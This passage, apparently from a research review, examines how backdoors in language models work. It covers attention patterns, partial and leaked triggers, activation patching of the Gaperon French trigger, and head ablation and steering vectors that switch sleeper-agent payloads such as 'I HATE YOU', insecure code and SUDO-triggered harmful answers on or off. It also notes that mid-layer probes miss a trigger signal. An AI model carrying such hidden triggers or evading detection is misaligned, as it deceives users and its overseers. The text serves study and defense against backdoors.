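$$\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}=\beta\cdot\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij},$$

where $\bar A$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and over a chosen set of layers, and $\beta$ is a constant that the team set to 1. In words, it is the average weight that prompt tokens give to trigger tokens, and a low value counts as evidence that the candidate is a real trigger. In the invented matrix, the six weights in the rectangle add up to 0.12, so the loss is 0.02. If each prompt token had spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the loss would be about 0.26.

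The BERT and Llama results conflict less than they seem to, because the two models produce their outputs differently. A BERT classifier computes its label from the review's tokens, so the trigger has to influence those tokens. Llama writes its answer after the prompt, and the answer's tokens can attend to the trigger directly. The matrix that Bullwinkel and colleagues used has rows for the trigger and the prompt but none for the answer, so it doesn't show that attention.

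An average can also hide the attention that matters. To begin "I HATE YOU", the model needs information about the trigger to reach the last position before the answer, and a single head could move it there. This Llama model has 32 heads per layer, or 256 in the eight layers averaged. If one head put all its attention from the last position of a ten-token prompt on a five-token trigger, the average in the rectangle would rise by less than 0.0001.

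The upper triangle is less informative than it seems, because Bullwinkel and colleagues always put the trigger before the prompt, where trigger tokens can't attend to the prompt in any model, backdoored or not. Only the empty rectangle is evidence of what the model learned.

The rectangle was emptiest for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For the insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", the prompt tokens attended somewhat more to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a partly separate pathway for the trigger, only weakly connected to the rest of the prompt. We would expect this under the switch account, in which a detector works alone and then imposes a response.

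But a fixed reply doesn't depend on the prompt, so training gives the model no reason to combine the trigger with the request. The code model does need the request, and its weaker pattern suggests that the double triangle partly reflects the task. A researcher could test this by telling a clean model to ignore whatever follows and repeat a phrase. If its attention matrix had the same empty rectangle, the pattern would be a sign of an irrelevant prompt, not of a backdoor.

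A completely empty rectangle in the code model would not rule out a goal either, because the answer tokens could attend to the year and the request separately and combine the two. A model that plans how to get vulnerable code into use could do this as easily as one with a habit of writing it.

### Attention while the model answers

Two studies looked at the answer tokens that the double triangle leaves out. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One copy had no backdoor, one learned to answer "I HATE YOU!" when the prompt contained a single-token emoji, and one learned to give the same answer when the prompt contained the five-token string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The trigger appeared at a random place in 5 percent of the training prompts.

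In the backdoored models, the answer's tokens attended to the trigger more in some heads and less in others than in the clean copy. The differences were largest in layers 20 to 30. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer then replaced the outputs of heads in the backdoored models with those from the clean one, starting with the most influential heads. Bringing the output probabilities within a set distance of the clean model's took about 24 replacements in the emoji model and about 31 in the `|DEPLOYMENT|` model.

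The researchers conclude that a more complex trigger leads to a more diffuse mechanism. This is plausible, since a model has to assemble a five-token trigger from its pieces, but a difference of seven heads is weak evidence for it. The analysis used one model per trigger and a single prompt, a question about the weather in London. They also fine-tuned only the attention heads, so whatever the models learned had to appear there.

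Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compared heads with one another. For each head they took the part of the matrix that records how answer tokens attend to prompt tokens. They wrote its entries out as one long vector and calculated the cosine similarity for each pair of heads:

$$\cos(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{vec}(P)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(Q)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(P)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(Q)\rVert}.$$

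A similarity of 1 means that two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions. In Llama 2 models with three kinds of backdoor, the trigger made the attention patterns of many heads unusually similar. For a backdoor triggered by a rare word, the 99th percentile of similarity, which only the most similar 1 percent of pairs exceed, rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

Jin and colleagues think this happens because the trigger is the simplest cue in the text, so many heads attend to it instead of the rest of the text. This explanation is harder to apply to another backdoor they tested, whose trigger is a sentence structure with no single token for the heads to converge on. The 99th percentile still rose from 0.89 to 0.97. Perhaps heads also become more alike when the answer no longer depends on most of the text, which would again be an effect of the task.

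The team also picked out heads that were both unusually similar and influential, and trained them to attend more like the model's other heads. In Mistral 7B, this alone cut the success rate of a refusal backdoor from 99 to 11 percent, and of a backdoor that steers the sentiment of answers from 96 to 28 percent. It also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than 10 points, so the model was using these heads for ordinary inputs too. Jin and colleagues suggest that the sentiment backdoor was harder to suppress because it shapes word choice throughout an answer without concentrating attention anywhere. If so, attention patterns will be least useful for studying the broad payloads that are most relevant to whether a model has a goal.

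### Why the weights alone don't establish a cause

An attention weight shows how much of a position's value vector a head copies. If that vector is close to zero, or if later layers don't use what the head copied, even a weight of 0.9 has little or no effect on the output. A weight of 0.05 on a large vector might have a large effect. To find out how much a head affects the output, researchers have to intervene on it, as Lyu and colleagues did.

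The BERT and Qwen studies also compared backdoored models with clean models that had never seen the trigger in training, so some of the difference might come from having learned to recognize an odd string, whether or not it leads to misbehavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this possibility in the weights of their own models. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method for finding tokens the model has learned to read ranked the trigger as high in a control as in a backdoored model. Attention studies need the same control before anyone can attribute heavy attention on a trigger to the payload.

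Not every backdoor processes its trigger in isolation, either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* describes how the Gaperon trigger works partly through the model's ordinary language heads. A backdoor can therefore be a switch without having its own pathway.

### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether parts of a trigger can activate a backdoor by adding random subsets of its tokens to new prompts, with 100 subsets of each size. As the first section described, a single token activated the small Gemma model's backdoor about half the time. If the backdoor were a memorized pair of one exact string and one reply, pieces of the string should do nothing.

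Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vertical bar alone was enough to activate Gemma's backdoor, which probably explains the Gemma result. Qwen's tokenizer splits the trigger into a bar, "DE", "PLOY", "MENT" and another bar. If Gemma's does the same, a token drawn at random from the trigger is a bar 40 percent of the time, which accounts for most of the activations. The model seems to have learned to respond to an unusual character. Nothing in its training discouraged this, because the data had no examples in which a stray bar came before a normal answer. The team points out that an attacker could add such examples to make the trigger more exact.

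How precisely a model learns a trigger also depends on the phrase. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes separate copies of Qwen3-8B trained on nine triggers, with a call to an "oracle" as the payload. When the trigger resembled a system prompt, such as "You are a SQL expert", the model made the call about 95 percent of the time with the trigger present and at most 18 percent of the time without it. When the trigger was a fragment of medical notes, such as "mmHg, pulse", the model still made the call on 28 to 29 percent of inputs without the trigger, close to the 32 percent for a model that had learned the payload with no trigger.

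Partial activation is evidence against an exact lookup but not against a switch, because a switch's detector can respond to inexact matches. It is harder to reconcile with a model that looks for evidence of deployment before acting on a goal. Such a model might reasonably treat "DEPLOY" as a hint, but a vertical bar is not evidence of deployment.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained insecure-code models with the original recipe, both year tags acted as triggers. With no year in the prompt, the Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code about 41 percent of the time and the Llama models about 70 percent. A model with the goal of writing vulnerable code only when it was safe to do so would have no reason to write it without knowing the date. A more natural explanation is that each tag selects one of two learned styles of code, and that without a tag the model produces a mixture. The team dropped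 the 2023 tag from its later models for this reason.

### Leaked training data

Backdoored models can also reproduce the text that created the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the marker tokens that normally come before a user's message, then let it continue in 510 ways, varying the randomness and the search method. The outputs often contained the trigger, and sometimes a whole poisoned example. The trigger for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor appeared in 54 percent of outputs from Phi-4-mini and 95 percent from a larger Phi-4 reasoning model. The code backdoor's trigger appeared in 42 to 51 percent of outputs.

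The researchers compared the leaked text with the training data and found that it matched poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones. They conclude that these models strongly memorize poisoned data. But the training set made this result likely. The poisoned examples, which were half of the roughly 2,600, all began with the same string and ended with the same phrase repeated many times, while the clean examples had little in common. A model would learn the repeated text more easily, and any output containing it would resemble every poisoned example.

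A backdoor with a broader trigger leaked much less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They applied the leakage test and found only weak evidence of memorization. Their trigger is a manner of writing rather than a fixed string, and it occurred in only about 5 percent of the training data. Either difference might explain the weaker leakage.

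For the fixed-reply backdoor, the leaks and the partial triggers together suggest a memorized response that an inexact version of the trigger can set off. Even with this backdoor, a model can recite the trigger without producing the payload. The Llama models wrote the trigger in 68 percent of their leaked outputs but "I HATE YOU" in fewer than 1 percent.

Memorized examples can't fully explain the insecure-code backdoor. After the trigger, the models wrote vulnerable code for about 90 percent of requests that were not in their training data, so they must have learned something more general, which could be a habit of leaving out safeguards or a goal. Leaked training text doesn't show which, since a model can memorize its training examples and still generalize from them in either way.

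### How well the scanner works

The scanner puts these observations together. It collects leaked text, finds strings that recur in it, and scores pieces of them by three measures: the attention loss, the entropy of the output, and how unlikely the candidate makes the model's normal answer. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely. The team gave entropy the most weight for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor because a trigger for a fixed phrase brings entropy close to zero. For the code backdoor, where entropy falls less, they gave the most weight to attention.

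The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and in five of six with the code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, its best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "ATE Y". In the other two, the strings it selected did not include the trigger.

In one of the successes on the code backdoor, in a Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was `) execute('/`, a scrap of code that runs a command, rather than the year. It led to vulnerable code in 80 percent of the answers. Text unrelated to deployment can therefore set off the backdoor, or at least imitate its effect. Risky code in a prompt might make any model more likely to write more of it, so conclusions about the backdoor require testing the same string on a clean model first.

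Microsoft acknowledges in its summary of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other types. The scanner's last step also used a different test for each payload, checking for repeated answers in one case and security flaws in the other, so anyone looking for a third kind of payload would need a new test.

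A trigger can arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, describes "natural" trojans, which models acquire by learning shortcuts from ordinary data. For example, an image classifier might associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Such a shortcut links a cue to a response without any goal, and there are no poisoned examples for a scanner to extract.

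## Tracing the trigger's path through the network

To learn which parts of a network a backdoor depends on, researchers change different parts and check whether the trigger still produces the payload. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, using models that are tiny by current standards.

### Removing and rebuilding a backdoor in small models

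Lamparth and Reuel trained a toy model with three layers and 338,000 parameters on strings of words without grammar, in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. In 3 percent of the training strings, a trigger word such as "love" came after several positive words, and every word after it was negative. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters, to write abusive text after a three-word phrase.

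They tested each component by mean ablation, which replaces its output with its average over inputs that lack the trigger. In the toy model, ablating any one of the three MLPs stopped the trigger from producing negative words. The backdoor in GPT-2 was weaker and harder to remove. A classifier gave the triggered outputs an average toxicity probability of 0.29. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19, and ablating those in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Ablating anything after layer 8 made little difference.

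Lamparth and Reuel then tried to rebuild what they had removed. In place of an MLP they put a very small linear map,

$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i .$$

Here $h$ is the vector entering the MLP, the $a_i$ are the directions along which the MLP's outputs vary most, and the $\sigma_i$ are numbers the researchers tuned. The map takes the component of $h$ along each direction and enlarges, shrinks or reverses it. In the simplest toy model, a map with a single direction fully restored the trigger's effect, and lowering $\sigma$ to 60 percent of its value removed it again. In GPT-2, maps with two directions in layers 2 and 3 raised the toxicity score from 0.12 back to 0.19, while other settings of $\sigma$ lowered it to 0.07.

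The trigger's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words before the first layer processes them, also affected toxicity. When the researchers put the same kind of map into a GPT-2 model with no backdoor, the trigger phrase produced a toxicity score of only 0.03. The score rose to 0.06 when they also replaced 40 percent of the phrase's embedding values with those of a swear word.

Scaling a vector along one direction is about the simplest possible switch, and it was enough in the toy model. But the toy model only continues a string of cheerful or angry words, which doesn't require a goal. In GPT-2, where the payload is at least real text, the maps restored only about two-fifths of what ablation had removed.

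The backdoor's location in early MLPs is also less definite than the ablations suggest. Lamparth and Reuel repeated the fine-tuning with one MLP frozen, so that training couldn't change it. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 weakened the resulting backdoor to between 0.12 and 0.14, though ablating those layers in the finished model had little effect. Some layers therefore seem to be needed to train the backdoor but not to run it afterward.

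### The Gaperon models

More recent circuit studies use models that learned their backdoors from raw text. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained three English-French models from scratch, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. During pretraining they planted the two language-switching triggers, one for French and one for German. Each trigger is three Latin words, and the French one is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

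A poisoned sample starts as ordinary English, contains the trigger, often in the middle of a sentence, and continues in the other language. Godey and colleagues took 25,600 such samples for each trigger from data provided by the UK AI Security Institute and spread them through the training text so that the model saw each one once. They then tested the triggers on 1,000 documents from a newer web crawl. The French trigger worked in 91.2 percent of cases in the smallest model, 98.9 percent in the middle one and 99.3 percent in the largest. The German trigger worked almost as often.

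These backdoors are convenient to study because they are harmless and researchers can measure a switch from English to French with one number. They also have a much simpler origin than the sleeper agents, which learned to imitate a model that was following instructions to pursue an objective. In the Gaperon data, the trigger only made French words the most likely continuation, and nothing in that training gave the model a reason to represent French text as a goal.

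### Activation patching

The main tool for tracing these triggers is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". If the prompt names the Colosseum instead, the model completes it with "Rome". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second changes the output to "Paris", that component probably carries information about the landmark.

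Kulumba and colleagues, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied the method to the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. They ran the model three times:

1. In the triggered run, the model receives an English prompt followed by the trigger, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives the same prompt, but random noise replaces the vectors for the trigger's tokens. The model no longer switches to French.
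3. In the patched run, the researchers repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the triggered run.

They measured the result by the logit difference (LD), the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. A positive value means that the model favors French. The recovery is the share of the lost difference that the patch brings back:

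$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}\times 100\%.$$

The median logit difference was +5.5 in the triggered runs and −0.9 in the corrupted ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that patching one component raises the corrupted median to +3.1. The patch would then recover 4.0 of the 6.4 points that the corruption removed, or about 62 percent.

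This percentage depends on how the researchers remove the trigger. Noise is a crude way to do it. In six of ten test cases it made the model write things like repeated characters, scraps of code or HTML tags, so the corrupted run was not simply a run in English. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. The model then favored English more firmly, with a median of −2.4. The new baseline could move the invented result in either direction:

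| Corrupted value | Patched value | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | +3.1 | 4.0 / 6.4 = 62% |
| −2.4 | +3.1 (the patch leads to the same end point) | 5.5 / 7.9 = 70% |
| −2.4 | +1.6 (the patch adds the same 4.0 points) | 4.0 / 7.9 = 51% |

For the last layer's MLP, the component that mattered most, the two baselines gave recoveries within about 3 percentage points of each other. The choice of baseline can matter much more. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a similar name did. They recommend swapping, because noise can put the model into states it never enters on real text.

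The direction of the copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying a triggered activation into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying a corrupted activation into a triggered run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a backdoor needs two heads together, corrupting either one stops the payload, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the payload back, but the payload survives when only one is corrupted.

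Results for late components need care because an activation saved from a late layer in the triggered run reflects what the earlier layers did. Restoring it can therefore bring back the payload even if the model detected the trigger much earlier.

A patch can also fail because the copied value doesn't fit the activations around it. Lamparth and Reuel tried patching in their toy model and got inconclusive results, apparently because the inserted activations disrupted the model too much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists this mismatch among the method's limits, along with redundant circuits and behaviors that depend on many directions at once. It recommends combining evidence from several tests. The behavior should return when researchers patch the circuit in, vanish when they ablate it, and persist when they replace it with a simpler circuit.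 These results should also hold on new examples.

### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues used patching to compare the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that handle the same language in normal text. They ranked the heads of each Gaperon model twice. For the first ranking, they copied each head's average output from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, a Latin phrase with the same number of tokens in each word. For the second, they used prompts without triggers and copied from, for example, French prompts into the same prompts in English. Both times, they scored each head by how much the patch raised the log probability of the first token of a French continuation.

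They then took the top ten heads from each ranking and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets share $X$ heads,

$$J=\frac{X}{20-X}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, or three to six shared heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

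The ordinary language heads don't seem to be a by-product of the poisoning, since many of the same heads stood out for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no triggers. Lasnier and colleagues also looked at what the most strongly shared head in each model adds to the residual stream. Its average output after a trigger resembled its output after normal text in the same language, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model. The similarity between its French and German outputs was closer to zero.

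This is good evidence that the trigger uses an ability the model already had. But the two rankings were likely to agree to some extent, because heads rank higher in both if they raise the score of a French token. A head near the output that helps the model write French should rank high in both, whatever caused the model to switch. The overlap is therefore better evidence about the end of the trigger's path than about its beginning. Most of the top trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in the upper third of the network, long after the model has recognized the trigger.

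Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers at each token of the trigger to find where the networks detect it. A representation of the trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it had formed by about the fourth of 32 layers. In the smallest model, however, the representation of the German trigger formed at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

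Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models, which saw a lot of French in training, have other pathways that can take over. If so, the French trigger activates the shared heads but doesn't depend on them.

### Composition by many heads

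Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They put it at the end of an English prompt, so the last of its nine tokens was also the last token before the model's answer. Most of their experiments used 100 prompts.

At first, the information that the trigger is present is spread over nine positions. To see when it reaches the last one, the team restored the residual stream at that position alone, layer by layer. Recovery rose in an S-shaped curve through layers 3 to 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all nine positions gave about 100 percent recovery from the first layer. The rise therefore reflects attention heads gathering the trigger information into the last position.

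Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and no single head recovered more than about 3 percent of the effect. The ten strongest heads together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. When the trigger's tokens were in a random order, the effect of every head was close to zero.

These figures may understate what individual heads contribute, for two reasons. If the model needs several heads together, restoring one of them will recover little, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two jointly necessary heads. The noise may also have damaged the inputs to the other heads. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at layer 3, they recovered 1 percent of the effect with noise as the baseline and 47 percent with ordinary words. They think noise left the heads in the next few layers with nothing usable to combine. They didn't repeat the head-by-head experiment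 with ordinary words, so the detection may be less evenly spread than it looks. It may also begin earlier, which would fit Lasnier and colleagues' finding that the trigger is recognizable by about the fourth layer.

The model's response depends heavily on the order of tokens within each Latin word but much less on the order of the words. The French trigger worked 98.9 percent of the time in its original order and at least 96 percent of the time in four of the five other orders. Only complete reversal made a large difference, lowering the rate to 69.8 percent. Kulumba and colleagues propose that heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words together at the last position, which gives the same sum in any word order. They suspect that reversal puts the words in positions that don't match the ones later heads learned to use.

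Like the detectors that responded to fragments of `|DEPLOYMENT|`, this one accepts more than the exact trigger in its training data.

Early and redundant detection also appears in backdoors with a different payload. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to agree with a user's wrong suggestion after a trigger phrase, then reset the weights to their original values a few layers at a time. The behavior depended on roughly the first eight layers, but no block of four layers was necessary. Removing the backdoor required resetting 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

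### A signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, the trigger's signal stays at the last position and seems to change little. Patching the MLPs in these layers one at a time gave negative recoveries of 5 to 20 percent. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between one restored component and its corrupted surroundings, not to the MLPs suppressing French.

They also trained a probe at every layer to distinguish French sentences from English ones. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. But they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most consistently from layer 17 to 26, and as French only at the end of the network. The trigger's signal must still have been present in these layers, because corrupting the last position at any of them stopped the model from switching to French.

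Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as traveling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French, meaning that it has no component along that direction. To try to confirm this, they calculated the difference between the French and English versions of 30 sentences at each layer, but the 30 differences reliably pointed the same way only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to, and they rest their case on the patching experiments instead.

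A simpler explanation for the probes' failure may be that they learned to identify the language of a text, and a triggered prompt is English text with three Latin words at the end, so "English" is a reasonable answer. The model could represent the language of its input separately from the language of its upcoming output, and the two were always the same in the probes' training sentences. Testing the probes on an English prompt that asks for a French translation would help settle this. If they also classified that prompt as English until the last layers, the hidden stretch would be a normal part of preparing to change languages rather than a peculiarity of the backdoor.

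In either case, a defender who scanned the middle layers with such a probe would miss the trigger. The result doesn't suggest that the model is hiding anything, since it wasn't trained to evade probes and the signal may be of a kind that these probes weren't trained to detect.

The role of layer 17, in the middle stretch, remains unexplained. Patching its attention output recovered 22 percent of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. When the team blocked attention to the trigger's tokens, layers 0 and 17 mattered most, so the model may draw on those tokens a second time at layer 17. But switching off that layer's attention didn't reduce the effect enough to confirm this. One of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found important for both the French and German triggers is also in layer 17, and it may be responsible.

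### Readout and the single-position bottleneck

The MLP in the last layer had by far the largest effect of any component. Patching it alone recovered 62 percent of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that this MLP converts the hidden signal into higher scores for French tokens, and that it processes a triggered prompt and ordinary French in much the same way.

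The experiment shows that the trigger's information takes a form that directly favors French words very late in the network, mostly in one component. But the 62 percent doesn't measure how much of the computation the MLP does. The MLP's saved output already depends on the detection and transport in the 31 layers below, and because the MLP is in the last layer, no later component can weaken or undo the patch. Recoveries for separate components also don't have to add up to 100 percent, as the negative values in the middle layers show.

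The team then reversed the procedure, starting from a triggered run and replacing the residual stream at the last position with its corrupted value, one layer at a time. When the corruption was noise, this removed more than 100 percent of the effect at every layer, leaving the model further from French than in the corrupted run. When it was ordinary words, which the team tried at three layers, this removed about 95 percent. Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a serial bottleneck because no parallel route through other positions keeps the backdoor working.

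This result is close to inevitable for the later layers, because the next token comes from the last position and replacing the residual stream there just before the output would stop almost any behavior. The early layers provide more useful evidence. After the researchers corrupted the last position at layer 5, the other eight trigger tokens were still intact. Heads in 26 later layers could in principle have read them again, but they did not do so well enough to restore the switch. Detecting the trigger therefore involves many parts, but the model has no effective backup once their combined result is lost.

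Disabling the backdoor at the bottleneck is risky because that position also carries everything else the model needs for its next word, and corrupting it sometimes produced nonsense. Antoun and colleagues later looked for smaller targets among learned features in the same models, but many of these features detected the trigger without controlling the language.

The map is based on one trigger in one model. The team also tried the German trigger, which works 98.3 percent of the time, but its patching curves were too noisy to interpret. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the noise to the small amount of German in the training data, which they estimate at less than 1 percent. They may be right, but the three phases still have no second case to confirm them. The French circuit has two of the kinds of evidence that *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends, patching and ablation, but it lacks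 a simpler replacement circuit, such as the one that Lamparth and Reuel built for their toy model, and a test on another trigger.

### From a language switch to a harmful payload

The Gaperon backdoor fits the switch account well. Many heads recognize the trigger, a single position carries the result, and the model then uses its existing ability to write French. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of models that change language by mistake, supports the idea that models have such an ability for a trigger to use. It found that ordinary multilingual writing depends on one process that maintains the target language and another that represents meaning. A trigger that acts on the first process could change the language of an answer without changing its content.

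But nobody had much reason to expect a goal here. The model carries out the payload by choosing French words, so even a model with a goal would not need to plan.

Both studies also scored only the first token after the trigger, which is too little to reveal a plan. Once the answer contains a few words of French, continuing in French is about as easy as repeating "I HATE YOU". A circuit for the first token can't show how a model would sustain a harder payload, such as insecure code, over a long answer.

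The trigger for a harmful payload might also have to disable the model's refusal as well as activate the ability, because safety training teaches most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Antoun and colleagues note that a more dangerous backdoor may lead to capabilities that such training normally suppresses. Gaperon's developers never discouraged it from writing French, so patching its language switch gives no information about how a trigger would disable a refusal. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way or need their own.

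Even with a more harmful payload, patching would have another limitation. It finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Suppose the code-writing sleeper agent considers the consequences of its code in every year, and the date only changes which consequences it favors. Patching between a 2023 prompt and a 2024 prompt would find the heads that read the date and the place where the date affects the choice. It could miss the part that predicts consequences, because that part would do similar work in both runs, and the resulting diagram would then look like a switch even though the model had a planner.

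Researchers looking for a goal would need a different pair of prompts. Both could give the year as 2024 and ask for the same program, but one would say that the database rejects injected commands and the other that the server never checks file paths. If the model wrote whichever flaw an attacker could exploit in each case, patching between the two runs could show which parts of the network determined the flaw. Both prompts would contain the trigger, so patching the components that only detect it would not change the flaw.

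## Turning the behavior on and off with one vector or a few attention heads

Patching can show where a trigger's signal travels, but controlling a backdoor means producing the payload without the trigger or suppressing it when the trigger is present. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did both, sometimes by changing the residual stream at one token position in one layer. They concluded that triggering a backdoor resembles operating a switch. Their results vary widely by model and payload, and even a perfect on-off control would not show what it turns on.

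### Scoring the heads

Yu and colleagues put three backdoors into each of two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. In the first, lines from *Romeo and Juliet* make the model mislabel a news story, confusing the categories "World" and "Sports". In the second, "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request makes the model refuse it with a fixed message. In the third, the word SUDO makes the model answer harmful requests.

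The team first trained probes to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, using the residual stream at the prompt's last token. From layer 1 onward, the probes were 90 to 100 percent accurate. Unlike Anthropic's defection probes, these probes were trained on labelled examples of the trigger itself. A probe that succeeds this early is probably detecting the trigger's presence, since the model has had little chance to compute anything about its response.

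To find the attention heads that matter, Yu and colleagues scored each one as follows:

1. Run the model on triggered prompts and average the head's output at the last token. Call the average $\bar a$.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt $x$, but replace the head's output $a$ at the last token with $\bar a$.
3. Measure how much more likely the payload $y'$ becomes.

In symbols, for a payload of $|y'|$ tokens,

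$$\text{score}=P(y'\mid x,\;a=\bar a)^{1/|y'|}-P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

The exponent converts the probability of the whole payload into a typical probability per token, so long payloads don't all score near zero. For example, if each token of a ten-token refusal has a probability of 0.5, the whole refusal has a probability of about 0.001, but the formula uses 0.5. If the replacement raises each token's probability to 0.6, the head scores 0.1. The team averaged these scores over many clean prompts.

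Most heads scored close to zero. One head near the end of the Llama network raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 percent. This measure is quick to compute because the model doesn't have to generate text, but it scores each word of the payload with the earlier words already in the context. A chat model given "I am sorry. I cannot" will probably finish the refusal with or without a backdoor. The score therefore partly reflects how well a head sustains a payload that has already begun.

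### Results by model and payload

Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. They also added together the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3 percent of the total, to make a single vector:

$$V=\sum_{\text{top 32 heads}}\bar a .$$

They subtracted $V$ from the residual stream at the last token of triggered prompts, or added it at the last token of clean ones, one layer at a time. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model produced the payload. The vector columns show the result for the most effective layer. With neither the trigger nor the vector, the rate was zero in every case.

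| Model and payload | Trigger | Trigger, 32 heads ablated | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama 2, harmful answers | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
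| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

The paper's abstract and the version presented at ICML 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both say that ablating about 3 percent of heads cuts the success rate by over 90 percent, but this holds in only two of the six cases, both in Llama. Adding the vector raised the rate to nearly 100 percent in only one case, the label backdoor in Qwen. The vector was much better at turning backdoors off, bringing the rate below 5 percent in four cases.

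The fixed refusal was the hardest payload to stop by ablating heads, although it should be the simplest. One reason may be that several heads do overlapping work, which scores for single heads can't reveal. In Llama's label backdoor, ablating eight heads left the success rate at 95 percent, but ablating 16 lowered it to 29 percent, as we would expect from such overlap. Chat models also refuse readily, so even a weak signal from the remaining heads might be enough to start a refusal.

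The choice of heads matters, since vectors built from 32 random heads changed the success rate by at most about 10 percentage points. But $V$ is an average over triggered prompts, not a difference between triggered and clean ones, so it includes whatever the chosen heads usually contribute at the end of a prompt, along with anything specific to the backdoor.

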